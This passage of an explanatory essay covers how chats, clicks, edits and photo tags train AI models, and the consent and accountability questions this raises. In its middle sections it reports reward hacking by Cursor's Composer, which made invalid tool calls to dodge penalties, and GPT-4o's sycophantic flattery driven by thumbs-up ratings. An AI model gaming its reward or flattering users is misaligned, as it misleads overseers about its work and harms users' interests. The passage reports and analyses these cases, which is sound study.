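# Consent and accountability when everyday use trains dual-use AI

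## From everyday use to a trained model

Most of what people now call artificial intelligence is built with machine learning, in which a program acquires an ability from examples instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. Chat assistants work this way, as do systems that recognise faces, transcribe speech or complete a line of code, and they all need enormous numbers of examples. Companies copy many of these from the open web and pay workers to produce others. They also collect examples from people who are only using a product, such as when someone asks an assistant for a recipe, sorts holiday photos, proves to a website that they are human, or scans a statue with a phone while playing Pokémon Go.

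Some of the resulting abilities are dual-use, meaning they serve ordinary civilian purposes as well as military, policing or harmful ones. A person who only wanted help with a spreadsheet may therefore have made a tiny contribution to a system that a stranger later uses for a purpose the person would reject.

### What training does

A model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, a developer runs examples through the formula, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

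A model with a single weight, *w*, illustrates how training works. It predicts the minutes a delivery takes as *w* times the distance in kilometres, and *w* starts at 2. One driver's 5-kilometre trip took 20 minutes, but the model predicts 10. If the error is the square of the difference, (5*w* − 20)², its slope at *w* = 2 is −100, so the error falls as *w* rises. The training rule subtracts a small multiple of the slope from the weight. With a multiple of 0.005, *w* goes from 2 to 2.5, and the prediction for that trip goes from 10 minutes to 12.5. The next trip changes *w* again. Large models have billions of weights, and each example slightly adjusts a great many of them at once, but the arithmetic is similar.

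Developers train large models in stages, and different companies sometimes carry out different stages (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). In the first stage, pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or sound through the model. With text, the model usually learns by predicting the next word. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has learned a great deal about the world but has not been trained for a particular task.

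Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of examples. For instance, a hospital supplier might train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output without being given the right answer, a person or a program scores it, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The score, or reward, can come from a mechanical check, such as whether code runs, or from people's preferences. Since people cannot score everything, developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Users' reactions matter most in reinforcement learning because products in use generate a steady flow of human preferences and developers keep updating models after release.

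### Content, labels and reactions

Interaction data is the record of what people do with a product. A training signal is any part of that record that a developer uses to change a model's weights. Users supply these signals in three ways, some of which they are much more likely to notice than others.

One way people's everyday use can help train a model is through the content they make. In March 2026, Microsoft's code-hosting company, GitHub, listed what it may take from people who use its coding assistant, Copilot. This includes what they type to the assistant, the code around their cursor, the comments and documentation they write, and the names of their files. People make this material for their own purposes, and a developer can use it as an example of how people write and work.

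Users also supply labels, which are descriptions that tell a model what an example shows. *The Ethics of AI* (Mühlhoff, 2025) describes the ESP game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn and colleagues put online in 2003. The game paired strangers who could not communicate and showed them the same picture. They scored when they typed the same word, so the best strategy was to type what the picture most obviously showed. In four months, about 14,000 unpaid players produced almost 1.3 million labels for about 290,000 images. Google acquired the game in 2006 to improve its image search. Facebook later got labels for faces by inviting users to tag their friends in photos. Mühlhoff notes that the ESP players knew what their labels were for, while Facebook did not tell its users that the tags would train face recognition. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023)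 puts reCAPTCHA, the puzzle that asks visitors to prove they are human, in the same category.

A thumbs-up under a chatbot's answer is also a label, but one that the user attaches to the model's own output. It is the standard example of *explicit feedback*, a judgement that the user means to give. Users rarely give explicit feedback, so developers are also interested in *implicit feedback*, a judgement that the developer infers from the user's behaviour.

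Search engines have relied on implicit feedback for years. According to Mühlhoff, a click on a Google result first goes to a Google server, which logs it and then forwards the user to the page. If the user immediately returns with the browser's back button, Google's system counts that as a sign of dissatisfaction. *Regulating the Feedback Effect* (2020), a book chapter on market concentration, gives the example of iPhone owners, who in effect confirm Siri's transcription each time they let the voice assistant go ahead with what it heard.

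*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) shows how far this can go. The researchers recruited 59 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and collected 1,336 questions that the workers asked language models over several turns. While the workers read the answers, the researchers recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to track where they were looking. A reward model given only the text predicted the workers' preferences with 55% accuracy, and adding the mouse and eye data raised that to 64%. Because the workers were recruited for a study, the result is evidence about what a company could extract, but it does not show that any chat product tracks its users' eyes.

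Implicit feedback is also easy to misread. A user may be happy with an answer and still not copy it, as *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out, so a missing reaction does not mean the user disliked the answer. Some answers also attract more reactions than others, whatever their quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tried to learn from the complaints and requests for clarification in logs of real chats. Using what the users wrote improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, harder ones. Developers who train on reactions tend to compensate for the noise by collecting many of them, so any one person's reaction has very little effect.

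### Training, storage and personalisation

A company can store a lot of someone's data without training a model on it. In the toy delivery model, the company has a file that records the driver's trip and a weight that the trip moved from 2 to 2.5. If the company deletes the file at the driver's request, the weight stays at 2.5. The company can find and erase a stored copy, but training changes numbers that millions of other examples have also changed. There is usually no entry in the model to look up and remove, even though large models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

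When someone asks an assistant to summarise a contract, the model computes an answer without changing its weights. Engineers call this inference. The contract affects only that answer unless the company keeps the exchange and later trains on it.

GitHub told its users that it does not train on private code repositories "at rest", and explained that it chose the phrase deliberately. The exclusion covers only code in storage. When the owner opens the same code with Copilot running, the snippets that Copilot processes become interaction data, and GitHub may train on them unless the owner has opted out. Users who remember only that GitHub does not train on private repositories may therefore not realise that it can train on parts of their private files.

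Personalisation means adjusting a service for one account. If an AI assistant takes into account that a user is vegetarian, that fact is often stored in a note, which the software adds to the model's input at the start of each conversation. The model's weights are the same for everyone. One action can feed both personalisation and training. When a logged-in user clicks on a search result, Google adds the search to that person's history and also uses the click to improve the ranking for everyone. Turning off either personalisation or training therefore does not necessarily turn off the other. Training can also be a means of personalisation. The company behind the code editor Cursor, for example, has been looking into training versions of its model on the coding habits of particular organisations.

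### Contributor, collector, developer, deployer

Suppose a programmer asks the AI agent built into Cursor, a code editor, to repair a function, then dislikes the result and undoes it. Her settings permit training, though she has never looked at them. She is the *contributor*, the person whose interaction data goes into training, knowingly or not. The company that runs Cursor and records the undone edit is the *collector*.

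*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains Composer, its own coding model, on everyday use. Software on the user's side turns reactions into signals. The team gathers billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process, from sessions with the current version and distils them into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all the model's weights, checks that the new version is no worse than the old one, and deploys it. One round takes about five hours, so by evening the programmer may be working with a model trained partly on her reactions that morning.

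The company that trains the model is the *developer*, and whoever puts it to use is the *deployer*. With Composer, Cursor is the collector, developer and deployer. Contributors can also be employees of the company or its parent. GitHub trained on the interactions of employees at Microsoft, its parent company, before it turned to its customers' data.

The same undone edit can also help train a model that other companies use. In the spring of 2026 Cursor began a partnership with SpaceXAI, the AI business of the rocket company SpaceX, and in July the two released Grok 4.5, a model they had trained together. Cursor announced that the training had included trillions of tokens of its data on how users work with code and software tools. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) calls the material "anonymized Cursor workflow data". SpaceXAI then offered the model in several ways, including direct access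 for other firms' software, add-ins for Microsoft Office, and gateways such as Databricks and Snowflake. If a bank builds a tool on Grok 4.5 through one of those gateways, the programmer, Cursor, SpaceXAI and the bank are four separate parties, and the bank doesn't know who the programmer is.

SpaceXAI also reported that Grok 4.5, with its safeguards off, scored 80.4% on CyberGym, a test in which an AI agent has to reproduce crashes and build working attacks on known software flaws. The company described the Cursor data as a way to improve coding and agentic work. Practice on real codebases plausibly helped with the attacks too, but this is a guess, and no part of the score can be traced to a single undone edit.

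Data, models and abilities can all pass from one organization to another along this chain. Photos from the dating site OkCupid ended up with a company that trained image recognition models. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, whose weights the Chinese developer Moonshot had released openly, so two developers shaped the result, and neither owes anything to the other's users. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on abilities without the original data or weights. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples, according to Bengio and colleagues.

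Companies themselves can also be sold. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's parent company, Anysphere, for $60 billion in stock, to get a coding agent that could compete with those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* dates the completion to 14 August. When Grok 4.5 came out in July, the data collector and the model developer were still separate companies, but a month later they had the same owner. Someone who accepted Cursor's terms in 2025 then had a relationship with SpaceX without having done anything further.

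### Consent, debts, blame and accountability

If a criminal used a model like this to break into a hospital's network, people would tend to ask whether the programmer and the companies did something wrong. That is at least four separate questions, and answering one leaves the others open.

The first question is whether the user consented to the training. GitHub uses an opt-out default, which means it trains on a user's data until the user switches the setting off. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) applied this default from 24 April to people on the free and individual plans, but not to customers on the business plans. It is open to dispute whether leaving the setting on counts as consent, and sometimes whether a signature does. Williams and Miceli describe Amazon delivery drivers whose vans carry cameras from the firm Netradyne. The recordings help train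 the system that monitors the drivers. The drivers must sign Netradyne's consent form to get the job, and the form does not describe them as people who train AI.

A person can freely agree to something and still deserve a share of the proceeds, so what contributors are owed is a separate issue from consent. Williams and Miceli argue that users' contributions are labour, so users should be able to seek payment as well as refuse. In its announcement, GitHub offers users thanks and the prospect of a better assistant.

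Mühlhoff argues that people in rich countries become "inevitably and involuntarily complicit" in what the big data firms do with AI merely by using digital media every day. Complicity usually means wrongfully contributing to a wrong that someone else commits. Most people don't blame someone for what they could not help or could not have known, so "involuntarily" seems to conflict with "complicit". The programmer's case depends on whether a person can be both.

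Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. It can apply to a party that did nothing blameworthy. For example, a developer that bought its data in good faith may still have to show a regulator where the data came from. A party that did wrong can also escape accountability because nobody outside can see what happened. Bengio and colleagues find that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop, safeguard and deploy the most advanced models, and that disclosure about training data is incomplete and inconsistent.

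## How chats, clicks and edits train generative models

A programmer who undoes a coding agent's edit may only want her function to work. Reinforcement learning cannot use the undo directly, because it needs a numerical reward that is higher for some outputs than for others. Someone at the company has to decide what reward an undone edit gets, and that decision shapes the model as much as users' behaviour does.

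### From a reaction to a reward

Autocomplete is a simple example of how use becomes a training signal. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next change and, if it is confident enough, displays it in the editor. The programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab or ignore it. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain a simplified version of the reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if users would accept it at least 25% of the time. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, showing the suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises its reward will show nothing when the chance of acceptance is lower.

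Cursor trains on these rewards with a policy gradient method, a kind of reinforcement learning that varies the model's outputs at random to find which ones earn higher rewards. Tab was handling over 400 million requests a day at the time, which gave Cursor many accepted and rejected suggestions to train on. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

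The same kind of training can change how a model answers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a coding assistant can fix a bug by making a small change or by rewriting the whole function. Users keep 60% of the small changes and 40% of the rewrites. A kept answer scores 1, an undone answer scores 0, and the assistant starts by choosing each method half the time.

Let a single number, *s*, stand for the assistant's leaning. It makes a small change with probability *P* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), so *s* = 0 gives 50%. The average reward is 0.6*P* + 0.4(1 − *P*), and its slope with respect to *s* is 0.2 × *P* × (1 − *P*), or 0.05 at the start. If each update adds ten times the slope to *s*, the first one moves *s* from 0 to 0.5 and *P* from 50% to 62%. Further updates continue the shift:

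| Updates | Share of small changes | Share of answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 62% | 52.4% |
| 2 | 73% | 54.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 55.9% |
| 4 | 84% | 56.9% |
| 5 | 88% | 57.5% |

After five updates the assistant rarely rewrites a function, although no user meant to teach it anything. Users who liked rewrites now seldom get them. The reward also doesn't record why people undid the rewrites, which may have been wrong, or correct but tedious to check.

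A real company would have to estimate the 60% and 40% from what users do. With only ten answers of each kind, rewrites would look better than small changes about one time in eight, just by luck. With 500 of each, that would almost never happen.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported results from the five-hour loop that trains Composer. Each cycle turns users' reactions to the current version, or checkpoint, into rewards and produces a new checkpoint. The new checkpoint must pass benchmarks, including Cursor's own CursorBench, before release.

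Most of a coding model's training takes place in simulated environments, where a program can check whether the code works. Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. Training on real users' reactions avoids having to simulate them, but it has to be done quickly. The policy gradient calculation is only valid for outputs from the model being updated, so reactions to the old version can't be used once the weights change. Cursor therefore needs new reactions to each checkpoint, and it can only get them by releasing the checkpoint to users.

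Cursor measured the effect with A/B tests, which give different users different versions at the same time. With Composer 1.5, the agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not give the number of users or a margin of error. The first two measures are also close to what the reward was built from, so they are good evidence that the training changed the behavior Cursor was targeting, but weaker evidence that the code itself got better.

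A model can also raise its reward without doing what the reward was supposed to encourage, which is known as reward hacking. Composer did this at least twice. Composer calls tools to do things like read a file or run a command, and in one case, Cursor was throwing out training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

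In the other, subtler case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so that part could not penalize it for code it did not write. Composer began to ask clarifying questions when an edit looked risky. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too much, so the model would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

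Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with reward hacking when it trains on real users, because people trying to get work done will complain, whereas a benchmark just records a higher score. They add that the reward has to capture what users want. The clarifying questions show why this condition matters, and the company noticed them because it happened to be watching a chart of editing rates.

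Users can also influence a model without supplying any rewards. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for the Copilot feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. It tests the most promising ones on a small percentage of real requests and tracks how often users accept or hide the suggestions. These reactions help decide which finished model everyone gets, even if they never change any model's weights.

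### Hearts, thumbs and GPT-4o

Most chat replies can't be tested the way an edit can, by checking whether it stays in the file. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tried using the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. But only about 0.1% of messages get a heart, mostly in conversations about personal writing, recommendations or bonding with the AI, and often as a friendly way to say goodbye.

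The team trained a reward model on a million replies, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether a reply would get one. Across ten past versions of the chatbot, the model's scores closely matched how the rate of hearts had changed in real use (a correlation of 0.95). The team then trained a version of Meta's Llama 3 model on three rewards. The helpfulness and safety rewards, based on expert annotators' judgements, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and the weight on hearts varied. In a live test, a weight of 0.1 on hearts produced 9.7% more hearts than a weight of zero, and a weight of 0.3 produced 28% more.

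Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, although Han and colleagues describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The replies became more "positive and bubbly", and with too much training on hearts the model began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" The reward model also gave low scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that has just refused their request. Filtering those examples out of the data barely helped, so the team left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

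A few months before that paper's final version, OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale. In late April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. A GPT‑4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. It called this an early assessment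 and said that changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data may also have contributed. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI tested the update before release. Its automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to go by the users' response. It finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday the problem was obvious, and on Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

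OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so they can miss much the same problems as the reward. If a model has learned to please people in ways that are bad for them, it will score well on a test of whether people are pleased. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results are good. It also accepted that it is "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

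### Learning from what people write

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 1–3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback. Some researchers instead infer preferences from physical signals such as mouse and eye movements. Chang and colleagues tracked both, using a webcam for the eyes, and found that the pointer follows the eyes closely on long replies, because readers have to scroll, but only weakly on short ones. When they used the predicted preferences to train eight language models, the improvement was almost three times as large as with a reward model that used only the text.

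The more common approach is to look at what the user types next. Nearly all the public research on this uses two collections of chats. WildChat has over a million conversations with ChatGPT models, from people who got free access in return for sharing their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of anonymous models.

It is unclear how much feedback these logs contain. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, used a language model to sort 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat and found that 17% were negative about the previous answer, 1% were positive and 82% were neither. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, also sorted WildChat messages with a language model, but counted any refinement or clarification of a request as feedback. They found that about 36% of follow-ups were renewed attempts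 that contained feedback. Liu and colleagues, at New York University, labelled 109 conversations by hand, and a language model's labels matched theirs on only 55% of messages when the choice was between positive, negative and no feedback. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but all the studies found that complaints are far more common than praise.

Praise can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read some of these conversations, they saw that users tended to praise the model for going along with requests it should have refused. They also tried a training method that makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This training lowered the small model Vicuna-7B's score on WildBench, a test built from difficult real requests, from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS data and to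 24.3 with WildChat. Another small model, Mistral-7B, barely changed with the LMSYS data but improved a lot with WildChat.

A user's complaint can show how to improve an answer. If a user writes "could you add some numbers?", a model can rewrite its earlier answer with numbers in it. The developer then has two answers to the same question and can train the model to prefer the second. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They also wrote a short profile of each user from past conversations. In a second method, they generated 64 answers to each request and used a reward model to pick the best and worst for that user.

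Both methods improved Llama. Jin and colleagues asked a stronger model to compare Llama's answers with the ones ChatGPT had originally given. The stronger model preferred Llama's answers 32.5% of the time before the training, and a little over half the time after training with either method. Ten human judges preferred the trained models to the original in 73–74% of comparisons. Scores on a test of maths and science questions also rose, though for that test the researchers had to simulate the users who pointed out mistakes.

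These gains from users' comments depended heavily on filtering with a reward model trained on more conventional preference data. Before training, Jin and colleagues threw out rewrites that the reward model rated below the original answer, along with other low-quality examples. With this filtering, the rewriting method gained 23.4 points on their test of real conversations, compared with 2.5 points without it.

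Liu and colleagues tried a similar idea with users' complaints and got mixed results. They had GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, rewrite answers in line with the complaints, then trained Vicuna on the rewrites. Vicuna's score on WildBench dropped from 26.0 to about 24. It scored nearly 29 when trained instead on answers that GPT-4o mini had written from scratch to randomly chosen requests, without seeing any complaints. One possible reason is that WildBench requests are quite specific, and a model trained on complaints may learn to guess at unstated wishes when it should follow the instructions. Jin and colleagues were mostly testing whether a model suited a particular user, and complaints should help more with that.

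Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to skip the rewriting. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user complains. The researchers run the same model again with the complaint added to its input and check how likely it now is to produce each piece of its original answer. The signal for each piece is

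log [probability after seeing the complaint ÷ probability before].

Suppose the model originally gave the word "water" a probability of 0.4, but gives it 0.04 when the user's complaint is included in its input. The signal is log(0.04/0.4), about −2.3, so training makes that word less likely in such a reply. The probability of "YES" stays the same or rises. If the user changes the subject instead, the probabilities hardly change, so the model learns almost nothing from that message.

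In one study, researchers trained four small models on 14,000 WildChat conversations that another team had selected for containing feedback. The gains were mostly modest. Qwen3-8B, for example, went from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions. The smaller Qwen3-4B improved much more on that test, from 37.9 to 46.1, but got slightly worse at hard maths and coding questions. When trained on conversations picked at random, Qwen3-8B gained less and also did slightly worse on the hard questions.

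The same researchers also trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged replies, and its AlpacaEval score halved, from 37.9 to 18.9. Many of the replies came from older models, and users had been unhappy with something in over half of the conversations. Even replies that users liked can be poor training data. Wang and colleagues trained a model to prefer replies that had satisfied users over its own answers, and its WildBench score fell from 48.7 to 42.9 after one round and 37.9 after two. When they instead trained the model to avoid replies that had annoyed users, the score rose to 51.7.

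### When users give the wrong lesson

Users are often annoyed when a model refuses a request, even when it is right to refuse. Peng and colleagues built a reward model from 186,000 WildChat replies, which they labelled according to how users had reacted. Their pipeline corrected 572 labels, about 0.3% of the data, where a user had complained about a justified refusal. When they trained another version without these corrections, accuracy fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on test questions where the right answer was to refuse, and rose from 72% to 97% on harmless questions where the right answer was to help. The uncorrected version was biased against refusing, so a developer that used it as a reward would be training a chatbot to comply with requests it should refuse.

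Users' politeness can also mislead training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes a simulation in which small models worked as shopping agents by day and trained each night on the tasks that a separate model judged successful from simulated customers' reactions. One customer wanted men's loafers in size 6.5 for under $60. The agent bought nothing, but the customer thanked it warmly for trying, and the judge gave that reaction full marks. In three of five runs, the agent learned from thanks like these on its first night, almost stopped buying things and never recovered.

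Kongsilp then built a judge that first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of the next five runs did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true outcome. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four runs had lost most of their gains.

In a customer service test, simulated customers sincerely thanked agents for work they had not done, because the customers could not see the database that showed whether their requests had been completed. Of the conversations the agents learned from, 80% were failures. The larger agents' success rate fell from 23% to 4% in a month. The success rate of agents that learned only from real successes also fell, to 13%, so misplaced thanks explain only part of the drop.

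The customers were simulated and the models were very small, and real users may be ruder. But the limit Kongsilp describes doesn't depend on model size, since a user's reaction can't contain information the user didn't have. A programmer who keeps an edit with a hidden security flaw sends the same signal as one who keeps a sound edit.

### How much user data goes in

It is harder to find out how much user data contributes to the products people use. Cursor says that each five-hour cycle draws on "billions of tokens" from user interactions, but not how many users, or what share of them, produced those tokens. In its two statements about GPT-4o, OpenAI did not say how many thumbs ratings it had trained on, how many people had given them or how much weight they carried against the other rewards. People may learn from a privacy policy that a company can train on their chats, but not how much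 it does so.

Meta's paper on hearts is more open than most. It gives the weights of the three rewards and the size of the training set, though it redacts the numbers on the chart comparing predicted hearts with real ones. Its figures allow a rough estimate of scale. The set contained about 100,000 examples with hearts. If each was a different reply, and one message in a thousand gets a heart, users must have received about 100 million messages.

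The academic studies publish exactly how many people their data came from because that data is public, and the numbers are often small. Jin and colleagues used conversations from 1,268 people and found that these worked better than the same amount of data from ten heavy users. Peng and colleagues likewise got better reward models when their examples came from more people. A company with hundreds of millions of users could therefore get useful training from a tiny fraction of them, but outsiders cannot tell whether it does that or uses data from nearly everyone.

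## How photos and voices train recognition models

Training face recognition differs from training a chatbot because the developer needs to know which photos show the same person. People supply that information when they tag a friend, sort an album or take another selfie.

### Faces as lists of numbers

A face recognition model turns each face image into a *face embedding*, a list of numbers computed so that lists for the same person are close together. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) describes a Google system that uses 128 numbers per face. Nobody decides beforehand what each number should measure. To compare two faces, the system subtracts one list from the other, squares the 128 differences and adds them up. FaceNet scales its lists so that this total, the squared distance, is always between 0 and 4.

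Google trained the model on sets of three images, called triplets. Image *a* and image *p* show one person, and image *n* shows someone else. The error for each triplet, called the triplet loss, is

max(0, d(a,p)² − d(a,n)² + m),

where d² is the squared distance between two images and *m* is a margin, which Google set at 0.2.

Suppose *a* shows Maria on a beach, *p* shows her in a winter hat, and *n* shows her sister. If the squared distance is 0.5 between the two pictures of Maria and 0.6 between the beach picture and her sister's, the loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.1. The model already places the beach picture closer to Maria's other picture than to her sister's, but only by half the 0.2 margin, so training adjusts the weights to widen the gap. If the distances later reach 0.4 and 0.65, the sum is −0.05, so the loss is zero and this triplet no longer changes the weights. Without the margin,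 the model could reach zero loss by giving every face the same list of numbers, since every distance would then be zero.

Most strangers look so different that their triplets have a loss of zero from early in training. Google's researchers therefore searched batches of about 1,800 faces for strangers whose embeddings were still close together.

The trained model also works on people who were not in its training data. Schroff and colleagues tested their models on about a million images of people excluded from training. With the threshold set so that one in a thousand pairs of photos showing different people would be accepted as the same person, their best model correctly matched 89.4% of the pairs that did show the same person. Maria's photos can therefore help a system recognise people she has never met, and a system can recognise Maria even if it was not trained on her photos.

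### Why albums and tags are valuable

A triplet needs two images that the developer knows show the same person, so a single photo of Maria can only serve as the stranger in someone else's triplet. Two photos make one matching pair, and 40 photos make 780. Google put around 40 faces of each person into a batch.

Photos for training face recognition models are hard to find, except of film stars. According to *Do We Really Need to Collect Millions of Faces* (2016), the largest public training set at the time had about 495,000 images, or some 46 per person, while Google had trained on 200 million images.

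The tags in an owner's album show which photos are of the same person. "Mom" on 200 photos works as well as a full name because training only uses the fact that the 200 faces match. Years of selfies are also useful because they show one face with and without a beard, in good and bad light, and at different ages.

In *DeepFace*, Facebook researchers Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014) measured how much more photos help face recognition. They trained a model to tell 4,030 people apart using about 1,000 photos of each, and it made errors on 8.7% of test images. When they kept the same people but used only a tenth of the photos, the error rate rose to 20.7%.

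Adding photos improves a recognition model less as the training collection grows. In a Google experiment, increasing the number of training images from 2.6 million to 26 million raised the share of same-person photo pairs that the model matched from 76.3% to 85.1%. Another tenfold increase added only about one percentage point. At that scale, one person's album makes very little difference.

Tags also contain mistakes. Facebook engineer vjeux noted in *The first non-trivial feature I've done at Facebook is now released* that users often put tags on people's bodies, feet or hands, so a company has to work out which face a tag belongs to.

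### Verifying, searching and classifying

The same photos can support three tasks that need different data:

| Task | What the developer needs for training | What the deployer needs in use |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying an identity, as when a phone unlocks | Several photos each of many people | One stored image of the person |
| Finding a person in a crowd | The same, preferably with everyday photos | A gallery of known faces to search |
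| Estimating age, sex or race | Faces labelled with the attribute; one photo per person can be enough | Only the new image |

Searching is much harder than verifying because the errors add up. If a system wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a thousand, searching for one face among a million people will return about 1,000 wrong matches. The quality of the photos matters too. *DeepFace for Unconstrained Face Recognition*, a set of slides by Taigman, Yang and colleagues (2014), listed results for the best algorithms in US government testing. With controlled photos, the right person was the top match 95.9% of the time among 1.6 million people. With ordinary web photos of celebrities, the figure was 56.7% among only 4,249. Holiday snaps resemble street-camera pictures more than mugshots do, so they are useful for training a system that has to find people in public.

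Photos can also form the gallery, the set of faces that a model searches. *Face Search at Scale* (2015) points out that suggesting a tag on a social network and looking for a suspect in a police database are both face searches. A user's tagged photo may train the model, let it identify her, or both.

Removing names from a set of photos gives no protection against their use for estimating race, because that doesn't require knowing who the people are. *Leveraging Billions of Faces to Overcome Performance Barriers in Unconstrained Face Recognition* (Taigman and Wolf, 2011) describes a system at the company Face.com that recognised people and estimated their age and ethnicity from the same store of example faces. *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem* (Harvey, 2022) lists two collections of Flickr photos, GeoFaces and Who Goes There, intended for ethnicity recognition.

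### Facebook's photo tags

Facebook launched Tag Suggestions in December 2010 (Mangalindan, 2010, *Facebook knows your face. Big deal!*). The feature compared the faces in a user's photos with photos that people had already tagged, then suggested whom to tag.

By 2014 Facebook had built DeepFace, a face recognition model trained on 4.4 million Facebook photos of 4,030 people. On a standard test of whether two celebrity photos show the same person, DeepFace scored 97.35% and people scored 97.53%.

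Mühlhoff treats users' tags as the labels that trained Facebook's face recognition. Taigman and colleagues do not mention tags and write only that "humans" labelled the faces, with about 3% errors. Tags are the most likely source, since it is hard to see where else Facebook would have found about 1,000 named photos of each of 4,030 people, but this is an inference.

It is also unclear what the people in the photos had agreed to. In *Unmasked*, published in *Science*, Bohannon (2015) reported that the DeepFace paper does not discuss consent. The November 2014 slides have the words "permission granted" beside the dataset but do not explain who gave permission or for what. Everyone who joined Facebook had accepted its general terms on the use of personal data. Yann LeCun, who ran the company's AI research, told Bohannon that the aim was to protect privacy, because DeepFace could alert people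 when they appeared in a photo and let them blur their faces.

Users in Illinois sued Facebook over the tagging feature under a state law on biometric data. In August 2019 a federal appeals court rejected Facebook's argument that they had suffered no concrete harm, and the company later settled for $650 million. In November 2021 it announced that it would shut the feature down and delete the face templates of more than a billion people. It did not delete the DeepFace model, which it had trained on users' photos.

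Bohannon also described NameTag, an American app meant to identify strangers through a phone or Google's smart glasses. Facebook sent its maker a cease and desist letter to stop it harvesting user information. SmarterArticles' *Meta Built Face Recognition for Smart Glasses* (2026) reports that, eleven years later, *WIRED* found a dormant face recognition system, also called NameTag, in the companion app for smart glasses made by Meta, Facebook's parent company. The app was on more than 50 million phones. Meta called the feature exploratory and removed the code on 5 June 2026, a day after the story appeared.

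### Ever and the photos it stored

About 12 million people installed Ever, a photo storage app. Its developer, Everalbum, also sold face recognition to businesses for uses such as security and access control. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, described the connection between the app and the face recognition business in its complaint *In the Matter of Everalbum, Inc.*

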